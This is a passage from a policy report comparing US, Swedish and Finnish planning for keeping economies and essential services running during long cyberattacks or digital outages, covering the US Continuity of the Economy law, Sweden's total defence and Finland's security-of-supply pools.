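The owners of a power station in Kazakhstan could not afford to replace its faulty systems, so workers ran one process by hand from 1 January. Each generating unit had 250 devices to control, and Kazakhstan reported "certain difficulties". Grenada, by contrast, called its manual customs system "just as efficient" as the computers. The power station's heavier workload probably explains much of the difference.

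Planners facing an attacker would also lack most of the advantages they had in 1999, when they knew the date and cause of the problem and could bring in extra staff and print forms beforehand. Once a payroll program could handle the year 2000 in testing, the fault would not come back in a new form, but an intruder who cannot get into one system will try another and may return to the first. The budget office, commenting on a draft of GAO's report, called Y2K a finite problem with a fixed deadline, much simpler than security, where the technical threat changes rapidly.

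The repairs may have made some attacks easier. Organisations suddenly had to give contractors access to systems that only trusted insiders had used before, and the Senate committee called this a credible security risk. GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for giving foreign nationals access to systems critical to air safety.

The work did produce system inventories and contingency plans that were useful beyond Y2K. According to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems before Y2K, and the Defense Department did not know how many critical ones it had. Without such an inventory, restoring systems after an attack would be very slow. The State Department also found that its new contingency plans would apply no matter what caused the systems they covered to fail.

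There is less evidence that any of this helped in a real crisis. When the ILOVEYOU virus spread in May 2000, key government services mostly kept running, but GAO did not attribute this to Y2K preparations. The main official reviews were finished by September 2000, too early to show whether the plans helped after the attacks of September 2001. A firm that had recently tested a backup office would presumably have recovered faster if it had kept its plan up to date.

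The national organisation ended before that response. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported that the council closed in the spring of 2000. That September, GAO wrote that nobody had sustained the same focused leadership across government. Recent audits had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies, including weak or missing plans for keeping services running.

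## What has the United States planned since 2020?

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) proposed that the United States plan for continuity of the economy as it had planned for continuity of government during the Cold War. Congress had set up the commission, chaired by Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, to find a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Many of its 82 recommendations were about preventing attacks or punishing attackers, but the continuity proposal, Recommendation 3.2, dealt with what to do after an attack had succeeded.

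King and Gallagher called a recovery plan "a fundamental pillar of deterrence". They reasoned that a foreign government has less to gain from attacking an economy that can restart quickly. Whether a plan deters an attack depends on what the attacker wants. A government hoping to delay American troops by paralysing ports might hold back if it expected the ports to reopen in two days. A ransomware gang would care much less about the national plan than about whether its victim could manage without computers. Either attacker would also have to believe that the recovery would work, which requires some public evidence, such as regular exercises. King and Gallagher gave no example of an attack that a recovery plan had prevented, but such examples are hard to find because governments rarely announce the attacks they decide against.

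The commission wanted planners to concentrate on systems that serve the whole country. It argued that local officials can usually handle a local failure, but that the loss of long-distance power lines, large transfers between banks or national freight would cause shortages even in places that nobody had attacked. The plan would leave out many industries, and the commission warned that most citizens could not rely on government help in the period after an attack.

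### What the law requires

Congress adopted much of this in section 9603 of the defence act for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Continuity of the economy plan*, fills about two printed pages. It requires the president to develop and maintain a plan for any cyberattack or other disaster that severely damages economic activity. The plan must be consistent with a free market and respect private property, which would be hard to reconcile with the price freezes and shop closures of the 1964 plan.

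Planners must first identify the most important economic functions. These include functions whose failure would endanger many lives, cause catastrophic losses or destroy public confidence. They also include functions that recovery depends on, which presumably include supplying fuel to repair crews.

The law then names the systems that planners should consider running first:

- bulk power and electricity transmission
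- financial systems, including wholesale payments, which are the large transfers between banks
- communications networks, data hosting and cloud services
- interstate oil and gas pipelines
- the transport of materials, food and medical supplies by road, rail, air and sea

Congress did not rank these systems against one another, which is the hardest part of the job.

The plan must also list the materials and goods that essential functions need. For these goods, the president must recommend whether to keep a national reserve, find ways to move supplies when normal transport fails, and give guidance on who should receive them first. Other clauses cover which workers should stay on the job if travel and remote work become difficult, and whether the government should extend credit to key companies. Planners must also identify the sectors that would need protected, verified copies of their data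 to recover quickly. That clause addresses falsified records, a problem Cold War planners largely overlooked.

The most contentious clause covers industrial control networks, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and generators. For each network whose failure would seriously harm the country, the plan must identify protective measures, which can include parallel services, stand-alone analog services or "significant hardening". At a waterworks, for example, a parallel service might be a second control system with separate connections, and an analog service might be gauges and valves that staff can use without a computer. Hardening would keep the existing system but make it more difficult to break into.

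The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had already objected to the analog idea in its *Comments on Selected Cybersecurity Priorities of the FY 2021 NDAA* (2020). It supported continuity planning in principle but wrote that separating control systems from other computer networks would be "neither simple nor desirable". Companies had spent decades connecting the two and had become much more efficient by doing so. The Chamber preferred joint defence of the existing networks, including segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

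The Chamber was reasonably concerned about cost, since the United States has nearly 70,000 water utilities and many are already short of money for security. But the Solarium Commission had suggested separate systems only where a failure would be catastrophic enough to justify them. Segmentation may keep an intruder away from the pumps, but it doesn't give the waterworks a backup if the intruder reaches them. The law allows either approach, so a plan could recommend hardening alone.

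This law required a first plan within two years and requires a new version at least every three years after that. The president must tell Congress what new laws and funding the plan would need. The law does not require companies to install anything, provides no money, and sets no penalty for a late plan.

### A report instead of a plan

The White House took nearly 15 months to assign the work, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2022), a Washington research institute. The job went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security. *After the Attack* (Harvey and Montgomery, 2023) describes how a CISA office with very little money for the task sent a report to the White House in January 2023, and how other agencies reviewed it for seven months before Congress received it that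 August.

The 29-page report concluded that existing plans and legal powers covered what Congress had asked for. The Record's *Lawmaker slams White House refusal to create plan for economy* quotes the report's warning that a plan with "a singular economic focus", together with new response frameworks, could cause confusion and duplicate existing arrangements.

This worry was reasonable because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already coordinates the federal response to hurricanes and other disasters, and a second set of instructions could hinder a power company trying to restore service. Harvey and Montgomery agreed that the government seemed to have most of the legal powers it would need, but they disagreed that its plans covered the economy. They drew much of their evidence from the report itself.

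The list they adapted from it has 11 existing policies and frameworks, each with a gap. The National Response Framework, the main guide to federal disaster response, did not focus on economic recovery, and officials had traditionally used it for regional or smaller events. A separate arrangement for coordinating business and infrastructure left out economic policy. States contributed unevenly to a national list of important infrastructure. The full list was also secret, which would limit its use in a crisis. Nobody had tested the procedure for responding to cyber incidents enough to know whether it would work on this scale.

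The report also recommended studying whether existing plans could cope with one failure setting off others. Officials probably could not have known that the plans were good enough before anyone had done that study. Harvey and Montgomery suspected that the long review by other agencies had produced the contradiction.

Mark Harvey had worked on resilience policy for the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions, from 2018 to 2020. Mark Montgomery had been the Solarium Commission's executive director, so he was judging the response to his own commission's recommendation. The record supports their complaint about outdated plans. The national infrastructure protection plan should have had a new edition by 2018, but neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had produced one by September 2023.

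Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, thought the White House was the problem. In FDD's *Cyber Catastrophe Recovery* (2023), a transcript of a public discussion, he complained that rival officials each thought they were in charge. He said CISA had been "set up to fail", and that the companies running 80% of critical infrastructure did not know whom to work with. Garbarino had a political reason to criticise a Democratic White House, but Tom Fanning, executive chairman of the power company Southern Company and head of CISA's advisory committee, raised a similar concern at the same event, saying that officials and companies needed to agree on their responsibilities and practise them before a disaster.

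Harvey and Montgomery proposed making the president's homeland security adviser the national coordinator for COTE, with a senior business executive as a partner. An official at the Department of Homeland Security would run the daily planning and exercises. In an emergency, executives from sectors such as power and banking could become temporary federal employees so they could take part in the president's decisions. Because each emergency order needs a signature on paper, the president would also travel with a set that lawyers had checked in advance.

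A coordinator would address Garbarino's complaint that nobody was in charge, but it would leave open what the coordinator should decide. The memo suggests triggers for activating a plan, such as people in an affected area losing access to their money, but does not set the order for repairing power, telephones and banks. Harvey and Montgomery left that work to a future planning team. Asking executives to help decide which industries come first also creates an obvious conflict of interest.

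### New documents and a smaller agency

President Biden answered part of the criticism in April 2024. He ordered new risk assessments and plans for each infrastructure sector, and a national plan every two years for managing the risks, according to *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025). CISA was to lead this work, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described it as the national coordinator for critical infrastructure.

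The analog idea made less progress. According to advisory recommendations that CISA (2024) published in October 2024, analog measures often take companies and whole sectors a long time to prepare. The advice was for the agency to concentrate until 2027 on improvements it could make quickly. That was sensible for an agency expecting trouble soon, but it meant delaying the measures that would help most if computers could not be trusted at all.

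In December 2024 CISA also published a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. The draft includes a severity scale that runs from level zero (white), an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to level five (black), an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The FBI would lead the effort to investigate and counter the attack, CISA would give technical help to the victims, and a special group would coordinate the agencies.

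These levels would help officials agree on how serious an attack was, but a black rating would not determine who got scarce fuel first. Ma and Montgomery thought the draft was unclear even about the roles of federal, state and local governments and of companies. Public consultation closed in February 2025. In late November 2026, Matthews still described the update as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

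The Solarium Commission had complained that declaring a cyber incident "significant" gave federal agencies no extra powers or funds. Congress responded in 2021 by creating a response and recovery fund that becomes available after a special declaration.

CISA, the agency responsible for national coordination, has had problems with its own capacity for years. *CISA Made Progress*, a Homeland Security audit of the agency's response to the 2020 SolarWinds breach, found that CISA had lacked enough staff, secure space and backup communications. CISA had not fully prepared to lose its own systems, and the audit recommended that it update its continuity plan.

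For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third, though a House committee approved a budget cut of only 5%. The administration also abolished an advisory council that had given companies legal protection when they shared information with the government. According to Ma and Montgomery, infrastructure companies then scaled back their contact with federal agencies because they feared their data would become public. A COTE plan depends on that contact, because only the companies know how quickly they can restart and what they need first.

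By October 2026 CISA was rebuilding. It planned to spend a year reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The review was part of a new strategy, CISA 2030, whose pillars are "defend, harden, prevail" (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). The strategy puts rapid response and the resilience of critical services ahead of "passive defense" (Coker, 2026, *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*).

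Meanwhile the federal government has been moving responsibility for preparedness to the states. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which called for states, local governments and individuals to take a larger role. States are well placed to open shelters or distribute water, and they know their own roads and suppliers. But the case for COTE rested on systems that no state controls. A state cannot restart the national payment system or decide which of several states gets a scarce transformer.

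Ma and Montgomery judged in their review that the government had fully carried out 35% of the Solarium Commission's original recommendations by October 2025, down from 48% a year earlier. Their only comments on COTE were that the 2023 response had largely dismissed Congress's concerns and that the Trump administration should resume the planning.

The next plan was due in 2026, either in January (three years after the original deadline) or in August (three years after the report was delivered). No new plan appears to have been published by early December. Congress may have received one privately, since the public first learned of the 2023 report through a news site. But a secret plan would be little help to most of the companies and local officials who would have to carry it out, and it would hardly deter attackers who didn't know about it.

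In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a government-wide effort to modernise federal systems. Days later, Nick Leiserson asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" against attacks that use AI, in testimony published by the Institute for Security and Technology as *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026). Better defences would not settle how to run the economy during a long failure of digital systems.

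### Payments, deliveries and the order of restart

The government has tools for parts of a payments crisis. The Federal Reserve can lend to banks in an emergency and ship banknotes, as it did by air to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it had to set up special lending programs quickly. Other federal agencies rushed out aid programs with little oversight, and Harvey and Montgomery blame that haste for widespread fraud. They argue that rehearsed plans would have given officials better choices.

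Continuity of the Economy (COTE) planning has produced no public procedure for a national failure of cards, cash machines and bank transfers. The 2021 law requires planners to consider wholesale payments, but it doesn't mention how households would buy groceries. In 1961, by contrast, a bank branch manager cut off from head office could follow written rules on what to pay out and what to refuse.

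FEMA has experience delivering supplies to disaster areas, usually from an undamaged region nearby. The Defense Production Act also lets the government require companies to fill priority orders first. Most of the act's powers, including this one, lapse unless Congress renews them, and they were due to expire in September 2025. Ma and Montgomery saw the renewal as a chance to make cybersecurity services a national security priority under the act.

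Carrying out the law's instructions on deliveries would fill some of the gaps. A fuel distributor could then work from a list of essential goods, a decision on reserves and guidance on who gets supplies first. According to Harvey and Montgomery, the 2023 report surveyed existing policies but included no decisions on how to change them. No COTE document published since then has provided the list, the decision on reserves or the guidance.

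The least developed part of US planning is the order in which systems would be restarted. Officials have several lists of important banks, power facilities and other assets, but most cover a single sector. One list, meant to identify the most critical infrastructure, leaves out cloud providers. Some telecommunications priorities still rest on a 1934 law that takes no account of internet providers or their data centres. Even good lists would need to be combined, because water treatment and gas pipelines need electricity, while power stations need water for cooling and often gas for fuel. A team that ranked each industry separately could send every crew to a site that could not restart until another did.

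CISA is still working on this problem. In a memo of 2 November 2026, its acting director, Nick Andersen, told senior staff to focus on risky dependencies between different kinds of infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). The guidance also covered what senior officials need to know about national preparedness and CISA's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Officials would need this information to draw up an order of restart, which was legally due by January 2023. Parts of such an order may exist in secret, but companies have no public version to practise with in Cyber Storm, CISA's national cyber exercise.

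Puerto Rico's recovery from Hurricane Maria is a small example of what they might practise. Workers had to rebuild roads to reach the mobile phone towers, and they needed working phones to coordinate repairs to the power grid. At first each phone company had to send its own technician to every tower. Harvey told the FDD audience that the companies agreed only after the storm to repair one another's equipment, so that one person could do the work of three.

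## How does Sweden's total defence prepare for the loss of digital systems?

Sweden expects operators of essential services, such as water companies and hospitals, to be able to keep them going for at least two weeks, mainly on their own resources, in a war that disrupts society for three months or more. Swedish planners treat digital failure as one part of that war, alongside power cuts, sabotage and missing deliveries. The American continuity law doesn't specify how long services should be able to keep running.

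The armed forces and a few supporting agencies make up the military part of total defence. The other part, civil defence, includes state agencies, the 21 regions that run health care, the 290 municipalities that run schools and care for the elderly, companies, voluntary organisations and residents. Its tasks are to maintain society's most important functions, support the armed forces, protect civilians and keep up people's will to defend the country.

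When war threatens, the government can declare heightened alert at one of two levels. At the higher level, total defence means everything society does, according to Regeringen's *Gemensamma förutsättningar för utvecklingen av totalförsvaret 2025–2030* (2024), the government decision that sets the planning rules. The government can limit an alert to one part of the country or one kind of activity. An alert also lets it use laws that apply only in war or danger of war, as the armed forces and the civil defence agency explain in their joint planning guide, Försvarsmakten och MSB's *Utgångspunkter för totalförsvaret 2025–2030* (2025).

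These powers might not be available in a purely digital crisis. The government expects cyberattacks in peacetime and wants society to cope with them without an alert. If tills and warehouses stopped working across Sweden and nobody could tell who was responsible, ministers would have to decide that the country was in danger of war before they could use the wartime laws.

### Dismantled, then restarted

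During the Cold War, the neutral Swedish state kept large stores of food, fuel and medicine in case the country was cut off from trade. The government began dismantling civil defence after the Cold War ended. Jönsson recounts in *En introduktion till totalförsvar* that by the early 2000s planning for war had essentially stopped, and civil agencies prepared for peacetime crises instead.

The government resumed total defence planning in April 2015. By then shops, hospitals and town halls had moved much of their work onto computers, so planners could not simply reuse the old plans. The National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) report *Den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad* (2025) lists digitalisation among the changes that had made the task different. It also shows that the work restarted slowly, with no earmarked money for civil defence until 2018, when it received just over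 400 million kronor a year, or about 40 kronor per resident. Serious planning began only in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

In September 2024 the government announced a separate budget for civil defence, which rises from 8.5 billion kronor in 2025 to about 15 billion a year from 2028, or roughly 1,400 kronor per resident, according to Regeringen's *Ett starkare civilt försvar* (2024). The Government Offices of Sweden's *Defence Resolution 2025-2030* puts civil defence funding at more than 37.5 billion kronor by 2030, compared with more than 170 billion for the military. The yearly budgets add up to about twice the 37.5 billion, so that figure presumably counts only new money.

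The civil defence agency, MSB, had asked for more money than the government budgeted. Its report *Civilt försvar mot 2030* (2022) estimated that a strong enough civil defence would cost up to 27 billion kronor a year from 2026 to 2030. MSB later gave the government options of 10, 15 or 20 billion a year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *MSB submits report on priorities in civil defense*. The government's budget reaches 15 billion in 2028. These figures may not all cover the same things, but Sweden seems to be funding not much more than half of what the agency first thought necessary.

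### Three months of war, two weeks alone

The government intends the three-month assumption to give society time to change what it produces and how it moves goods, so that it could then endure a longer war. Planners no longer expect Sweden to lose all imports, because it belongs to the EU and NATO, but they do expect broken supply chains.

The two-week figure is for the worst part of the three months, such as the opening days of an attack with little or no warning. The government might then give the armed forces priority for transport and supplies, and nobody could count on deliveries. The Swedish Armed Forces and the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) want each essential service to have plans, stocks and staff ready for those two weeks. For the rest of the three months, organisations could again rely partly on one another. They would cut back their services, share what was left and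 switch to suppliers they had arranged beforehand. Households should be able to manage on their own for at least a week.

Two weeks would roughly have covered the Co-op's recovery in Britain in 2025, but not Marks & Spencer's. A Swedish wholesaler in Marks & Spencer's position would use up its two weeks and then depend on suppliers and hauliers, which might have lost their own systems in the same attack.

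The government argues that preparing for an armed attack also makes the country better at handling other crises. Generators, spare parts and trained staff are useful whatever the cause, but two weeks of diesel won't help a hospital work out which patient records an intruder has altered.

### Who has to do what

Swedish crisis planning starts from the rule that whoever is responsible for a service in normal times stays responsible in a crisis. A reform that took effect in October 2022 also set levels of duties for state agencies, which Myndigheten för totalförsvarsanalys, the agency that evaluates total defence, compares to a staircase. Every state agency has basic duties, about 60 "preparedness agencies" have more, and those that lead a sector or one of six regional areas have the most.

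Sweden initially had ten preparedness sectors, including energy, transport, financial services, health care, food and drinking water, and electronic communications. Another, "basic data", covers the official records that other agencies depend on, so Sweden plans for the supply of reliable data much as it does for food. In June 2025 the government added a sector for industry, construction and trade and another for foreign trade. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, has its own program for payments.

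The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB), which coordinates this structure, became the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar) on 1 January 2026. According to the agency's *Our mission*, Sweden needs to increase its capability rapidly, especially in civil defence. The agency coordinates preparations to keep the country supplied, and can store emergency goods for other agencies for a fee. An ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2025), Sweden's statute series, also makes it the representative of civil defence when civilians and the military need the same resources.

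Sweden's signals intelligence agency, FRA, which houses the national cybersecurity centre, took over the state's operational cyber work on 1 July 2026, as Nordic Defence Sector's *The cyber operations have been consolidated at FRA* reports. Putting the specialists in one place makes sense, but in a long outage the people planning for work without computers would need a forecast of when the computers would be back, and that would now have to come from another agency.

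### Working without IT

Swedish guidance is much more exact about how long a service must last than about how staff should run it without computers. Socialstyrelsen, the National Board of Health and Welfare, has set municipalities the goal of handling two weeks of crisis and war with their own resources, and wants them to plan how to keep services running.

A municipality's home care service, for example, sends staff to help elderly people with meals and medicine. If the addresses, visiting times and medicine lists exist only in a phone app, the staff can't do their rounds when the app fails, even though they still have the cars and the medicine. A weekly printout would keep most visits going, but after ten days it would omit people who had just left hospital and list doses that a doctor had since changed. Someone would have to correct it by hand and get the corrections to every team.

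Regions leave the details to the people who do the work. Region Värmland, in western Sweden, requires its units to write fallback routines for unplanned outages. One of these, *Reservrutin Sesam 2, webSesam, Visma webSesam* (2023), is a two-page routine, valid for two years, for the software used by the unit that supplies aids for people with disabilities. The units are probably the right level at which to write these routines, because their staff know better than any ministry which orders can wait. But each unit plans for the loss of its own program. If the whole region lost its network, units would start hundreds of these routines at once, and many would presumably require staff to phone or send a form to a colleague who was also offline.

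*Förmågan inom det civila försvaret 2026* (2026), a nationwide assessment by Sweden's civil defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar, concludes that fallback routines, spare parts, backup power and spreading equipment over several sites have made services more durable. But it judges that organisations still need better plans for working when they can get very little from outside.

Sweden's police, ambulance and rescue services use Rakel, a national radio network that doesn't depend on the commercial mobile networks. State agencies can also exchange information over SGSI, a protected network separate from the public internet. Both would help if public networks failed, but they are also digital systems, and an intruder could disable them.

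Reaching the public is harder. Many municipalities plan to open *trygghetspunkter* ("safety points"), places such as schools where residents can get information, warmth and help when ordinary services stop. Länsstyrelsen, the county administrative board, advises municipalities and agencies to prepare for public meetings and door-to-door visits, because the usual channels have failed easily in storms that cut power and telephones. It also wants alternatives in case someone deliberately jams those channels or the public stops trusting them. Swedish guidance rarely addresses this last problem, in which information still arrives but people no longer believe it.

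Sweden is also adding a digital channel, SE-Alert, which sends warnings straight to mobile phones. The authorities tested it in Stockholm and Gotland counties on 7 September 2026. Krisinformation.se's *Varningslarmet SE-Alert testas* (2026) reports that the test coincided with the quarterly test of the outdoor sirens. The phone alert can give instructions that a siren can't, but unlike a siren it needs a working mobile network.

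### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office examined civil defence from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that the government had not managed it effectively enough. Agencies did not know what they had to achieve or by when. The government had told them to consider total defence in all their work, but so vaguely that they did little about it or ignored it. Until 2022 most agencies looked only at their own organisation, and many sectors began structured talks with companies only towards the end of the period. Food was the exception, because the government had given that sector a clear assignment and money earlier. Short-term funding also made it difficult for agencies to start multi-year projects.

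Riksrevisionen recommended that the government decide who is responsible for what, specify what each must achieve and by when, and provide lasting funding. One option was to let the agencies that lead a sector issue binding rules. This would matter a good deal for fallbacks such as paper price lists in supermarkets, because if an agency can only encourage chains to keep them, probably only the chains that would have done so anyway will comply.

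The government largely agreed, but only about the years up to 2022. It replied that its management had improved markedly since then, citing the new budget, the two new sectors, the planning decisions of December 2024 and special assignments to 18 agencies. It promised an inquiry into binding rules. Parliament's defence committee accepted this in February 2026 and rejected every opposition proposal on the subject, according to Försvarsutskottet's *Riksrevisionens rapport om den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad*. But the committee's own earlier study of the energy, food and transport sectors, begun in 2023, had found that every preparedness agency in them wanted clearer goals from the government. Several also complained that the time they spent reporting on their preparations slowed the preparations down.

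The government has a fair point about 2022, because the two-week and three-month figures are much clearer than anything the auditors had. But the two-week figure is in a planning guide that the government describes as voluntary support, so an organisation that falls short of the figure has not necessarily broken any rule.

In its May 2026 assessment, the civil defence agency reports progress in all sectors but says the pace must still increase urgently. It names repair of damaged infrastructure, staffing and the ability to prioritise between competing needs as weak points. The agency is also concerned that private companies may not take the most helpful measures unless the state requires or finances them, because these measures seldom pay for themselves.

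Outsiders can't check much of this. The agency graded each sector on a four-point scale from "good" to "very deficient", but the grades are secret. It had little time and relied on a short questionnaire to the agencies leading each sector. It collected nothing directly from municipalities, and with few exceptions those agencies could not ask municipalities or companies either. So even readers of the secret version probably learn little about whether a particular town could pay its staff or run its home care on paper. The agency warns that the results are less certain than in earlier years.

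*Fortsatt allvarliga brister i Sveriges cybersäkerhetsarbete* (Myndigheten för civilt försvar, March 2026) reports that several of the 300 public bodies in the agency's 2025 survey lacked basic parts of systematic cybersecurity work. The survey measured protection, so it can't show how well those bodies would manage during an outage, but weak protection makes an outage more likely.

The government has since begun to address some of the gaps. Regeringen's *En modern personalförsörjning av det civila försvaret* (2026), a bill from July, would set clearer requirements for some organisations to plan and staff a wartime organisation. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för civilt försvar att utveckla nationell samordning* (2026), an order from September, requires the civil defence agency to develop national coordination of construction and repair work. An official inquiry proposed requirements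 in September 2024 for how municipalities and regions prepare for crisis and war, but the government was still considering them in February 2026.

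## How does Finland's security-of-supply system work?

Sweden's civil defence agency has had to judge companies' readiness mostly without asking them. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, by contrast, can order any business to hand over information the agency needs, and can threaten a fine if the business refuses. The Finnish system still relies mainly on voluntary work. In *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*, the employers' federation EK counts 1,500 companies as critical to security of supply. These companies plan for crises together in about thirty industry groups called pools.

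### The agency and its fund

The National Emergency Supply Agency has about 100 experts and answers to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. Each ministry remains responsible for security of supply in its own field, while the agency manages the state's emergency stocks, supports companies and tracks the country's overall preparedness. A new law replaced the 1992 Security of Supply Act on 1 April 2026 and made the agency an ordinary part of the civil service, according to the agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026).

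The new Act requires the chair and at least half the other members of the National Emergency Supply Council to come from business (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 177/2025 vp*, 2025). The council analyses threats and suggests priorities for the pools. Its chair, Topi Manner, runs the telecoms company Elisa.

The state budget covers the agency's running costs, about €25 million a year. The National Emergency Supply Fund, which is outside the budget, pays for stockpiles and other practical preparations. Its income comes from a levy on energy, which used to fall mainly on fossil fuels but has fallen mainly on electricity since April 2026. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* page puts the revenue at about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million (roughly €16 per resident) in 2027.

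The fund is worth about €2 billion, but most of that is goods in storage. The agency would need cash in a crisis, so the Act lets it borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission. That is more than the higher levy raises in six years. The fund can't build up a large cash reserve because any liquid assets above €150 million go to the state budget.

The agency can also pay a company to reserve production capacity for a crisis. This might be cheaper than storing goods that expire, but the factory would still need working machines and raw materials when the order came.

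### Inside the Digital Pool

A pool begins with an agreement between the agency and companies, an industry body or an authority. The agency then appoints members from companies, public bodies and voluntary organisations. The pool writes a general preparedness plan for its industry and helps member companies with their own plans. It also tells the agency how the industry is coping, which helps officials see when a problem in one industry could spread to another.

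The Digital Pool's chair, Hanna Kivelä, heads the Finnish business of technology company Fujitsu. The Finnish Defence Forces started the national TIETO exercises to practise handling disruptions and protecting telecommunications, and the pool gradually took them over. The exercises moved from the forest to offices and remote working, according to Teknologiateollisuus' *TIETO26 exercise puts the focus on crisis preparedness in food sector*.

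After the 2024 exercise, companies asked for more realistic situations from their own industries, so the pool built the next one around food and water. Teams were to train beforehand, play through the crisis and receive an assessment, and each company would also get its own detailed feedback. Kivelä wants senior managers to play alongside their staff. In 2024 only a small group from Fujitsu took part, but the company streamed the exercise to all its employees.

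Competing firms have practical reasons to join. A telecoms company can't test on its own what would happen if the power company and its own suppliers failed in the same week. The training also costs little. In the fuel and gas pools, for example, companies pay no fees and the courses are free, although participants cover their own travel, according to the Chemical Industry Federation's *Security of supply*.

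Rivals who meet regularly could also be tempted to divide up customers or agree on prices. In its 2024 decision on security of supply, the government told ministries and the agency not to distort competition unless they had weighty defence or national security reasons to do so in an emergency.

Companies in the network have told the agency that they value it and would like more exercises. Those surveys covered organisations already taking part, so they are little evidence of what firms that stayed away think. Participation has not guaranteed better security. The agency interviewed 140 critical companies and found their cyber capabilities still at the 2022 level, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*, although cybercrime had grown since then.

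### The government's goals

The law leaves the level of preparedness to the government, which set its current goals in October 2024. The government gave more weight to military threats and to hybrid threats, which combine methods such as sabotage and cyberattacks (Valtioneuvosto, 2024). It also warned that Finland could not prepare for every risk or control every serious disruption through security-of-supply measures.

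The government wants to prepare for digital failures with substitute procedures that cover whole systems, along with backup systems and data links. Its goals cover false records as well as missing ones, because it wants people to be able to trust the data in a crisis. It also wants fuel distribution and grocery supply to keep working through a long power failure.

The decision guides ministries, municipalities and the regional authorities that run health care, but it isn't legally binding. An EU directive on critical infrastructure, however, obliges critical operators to improve their resilience. Finnish ministries had until 17 July 2026 to name the critical operators in their fields, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Yhteiskunnan häiriönsietokyvyn kannalta kriittisten toimijoiden määrittäminen valmistumassa* (2026).

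### When ministers can use emergency powers

Finnish planners distinguish between a serious disruption in normal conditions and an emergency. The government can use the Emergency Powers Act only in an emergency. The act lets it control the supply of goods, energy and transport and, in some emergencies, oblige people to work.

The Act lists six emergency conditions, including war, the threat of war, dangerous epidemics and severe threats to the economy. In 2022 parliament added a condition for hybrid threats, which covers attacks on payments, energy supply and the information systems behind them. Finnish ministers could therefore use emergency powers against a broad cyberattack without first deciding that war was near, which Swedish ministers would have to do. The Finnish ministers would still need to show that the attack had seriously endangered vital functions across society.

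Under the normal procedure described in Brunila's *Reforming Emergency Practices in Finland* (2026), the government declares a state of emergency in cooperation with the president, then issues a decree listing the powers it wants to use and how far they extend. Parliament can keep the decree or repeal all or part of it, and officials can use the powers only after that vote. Under the *Emergency Preparedness Act* (Finlex, 2011), if waiting would seriously endanger the Act's purpose, the government can apply the powers at once for up to three months, but it must send that decree to parliament immediately.

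The first Emergency Powers Act dates from 1991, but as Brunila notes, no government used such powers until the COVID-19 pandemic. *Finland's Crisis Powers* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government sent parliament a bill for a new Act in November 2026. The committee that prepared the reform kept the basic procedure. Officials would be able to use extra powers only when their ordinary ones could not control the situation, and only as far as necessary, according to Ukkonen's slides, *Valmiuslaki MMM:n hallinnonalalla* (2026).

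Officials would have to manage the first days of many digital failures without these powers. The economy ministry can release most state stocks without an emergency, and the health ministry can release medical ones. In spring 2018, for example, the agency released seed after a poor harvest. The police can help the agency get stocks out. But the ministry would depend on contracts and goodwill to get a haulier to deliver to a hospital before the haulier's regular customers.

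### From grain stores to data links

Security of supply traditionally meant making sure the country had enough materials. The National Emergency Supply Agency's main concern is now to keep critical infrastructure, production and services running, according to its *Objectives* page.

The TOIMIVA project applies this idea to shops. The agency is working with grocery chains on a network of shops and filling stations that could keep operating in a crisis, with emergency generators to run the fuel pumps. They planned to test the network in 2026 in Kymenlaakso, in south-eastern Finland. Generators would not help a shop whose tills had failed, as Coop's did in 2021.

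The agency's main digital program, Digital Security 2030, has concentrated on detecting attacks and repairing damage. It paid for a new version of Havaro, a national system for detecting serious breaches, which can now also monitor cloud services. A second project, Merikarhu, is meant to have a ship ready at short notice to protect or repair undersea infrastructure in the Baltic. Both could shorten an outage, but neither provides paper records, such as a warehouse's pallet list, for working without computers. Juha Ilkka, who directs the program, said it was critical to develop backup systems and practise using them.

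Undersea cables matter because many Finnish services rely on computers or staff abroad. Under the government's goals, critical national data takes priority if international data traffic is cut or Finland has to restrict it. Besides a copy of the data in Finland, technicians there would need software that can run without contacting a foreign server, and the passwords and authority to run it.

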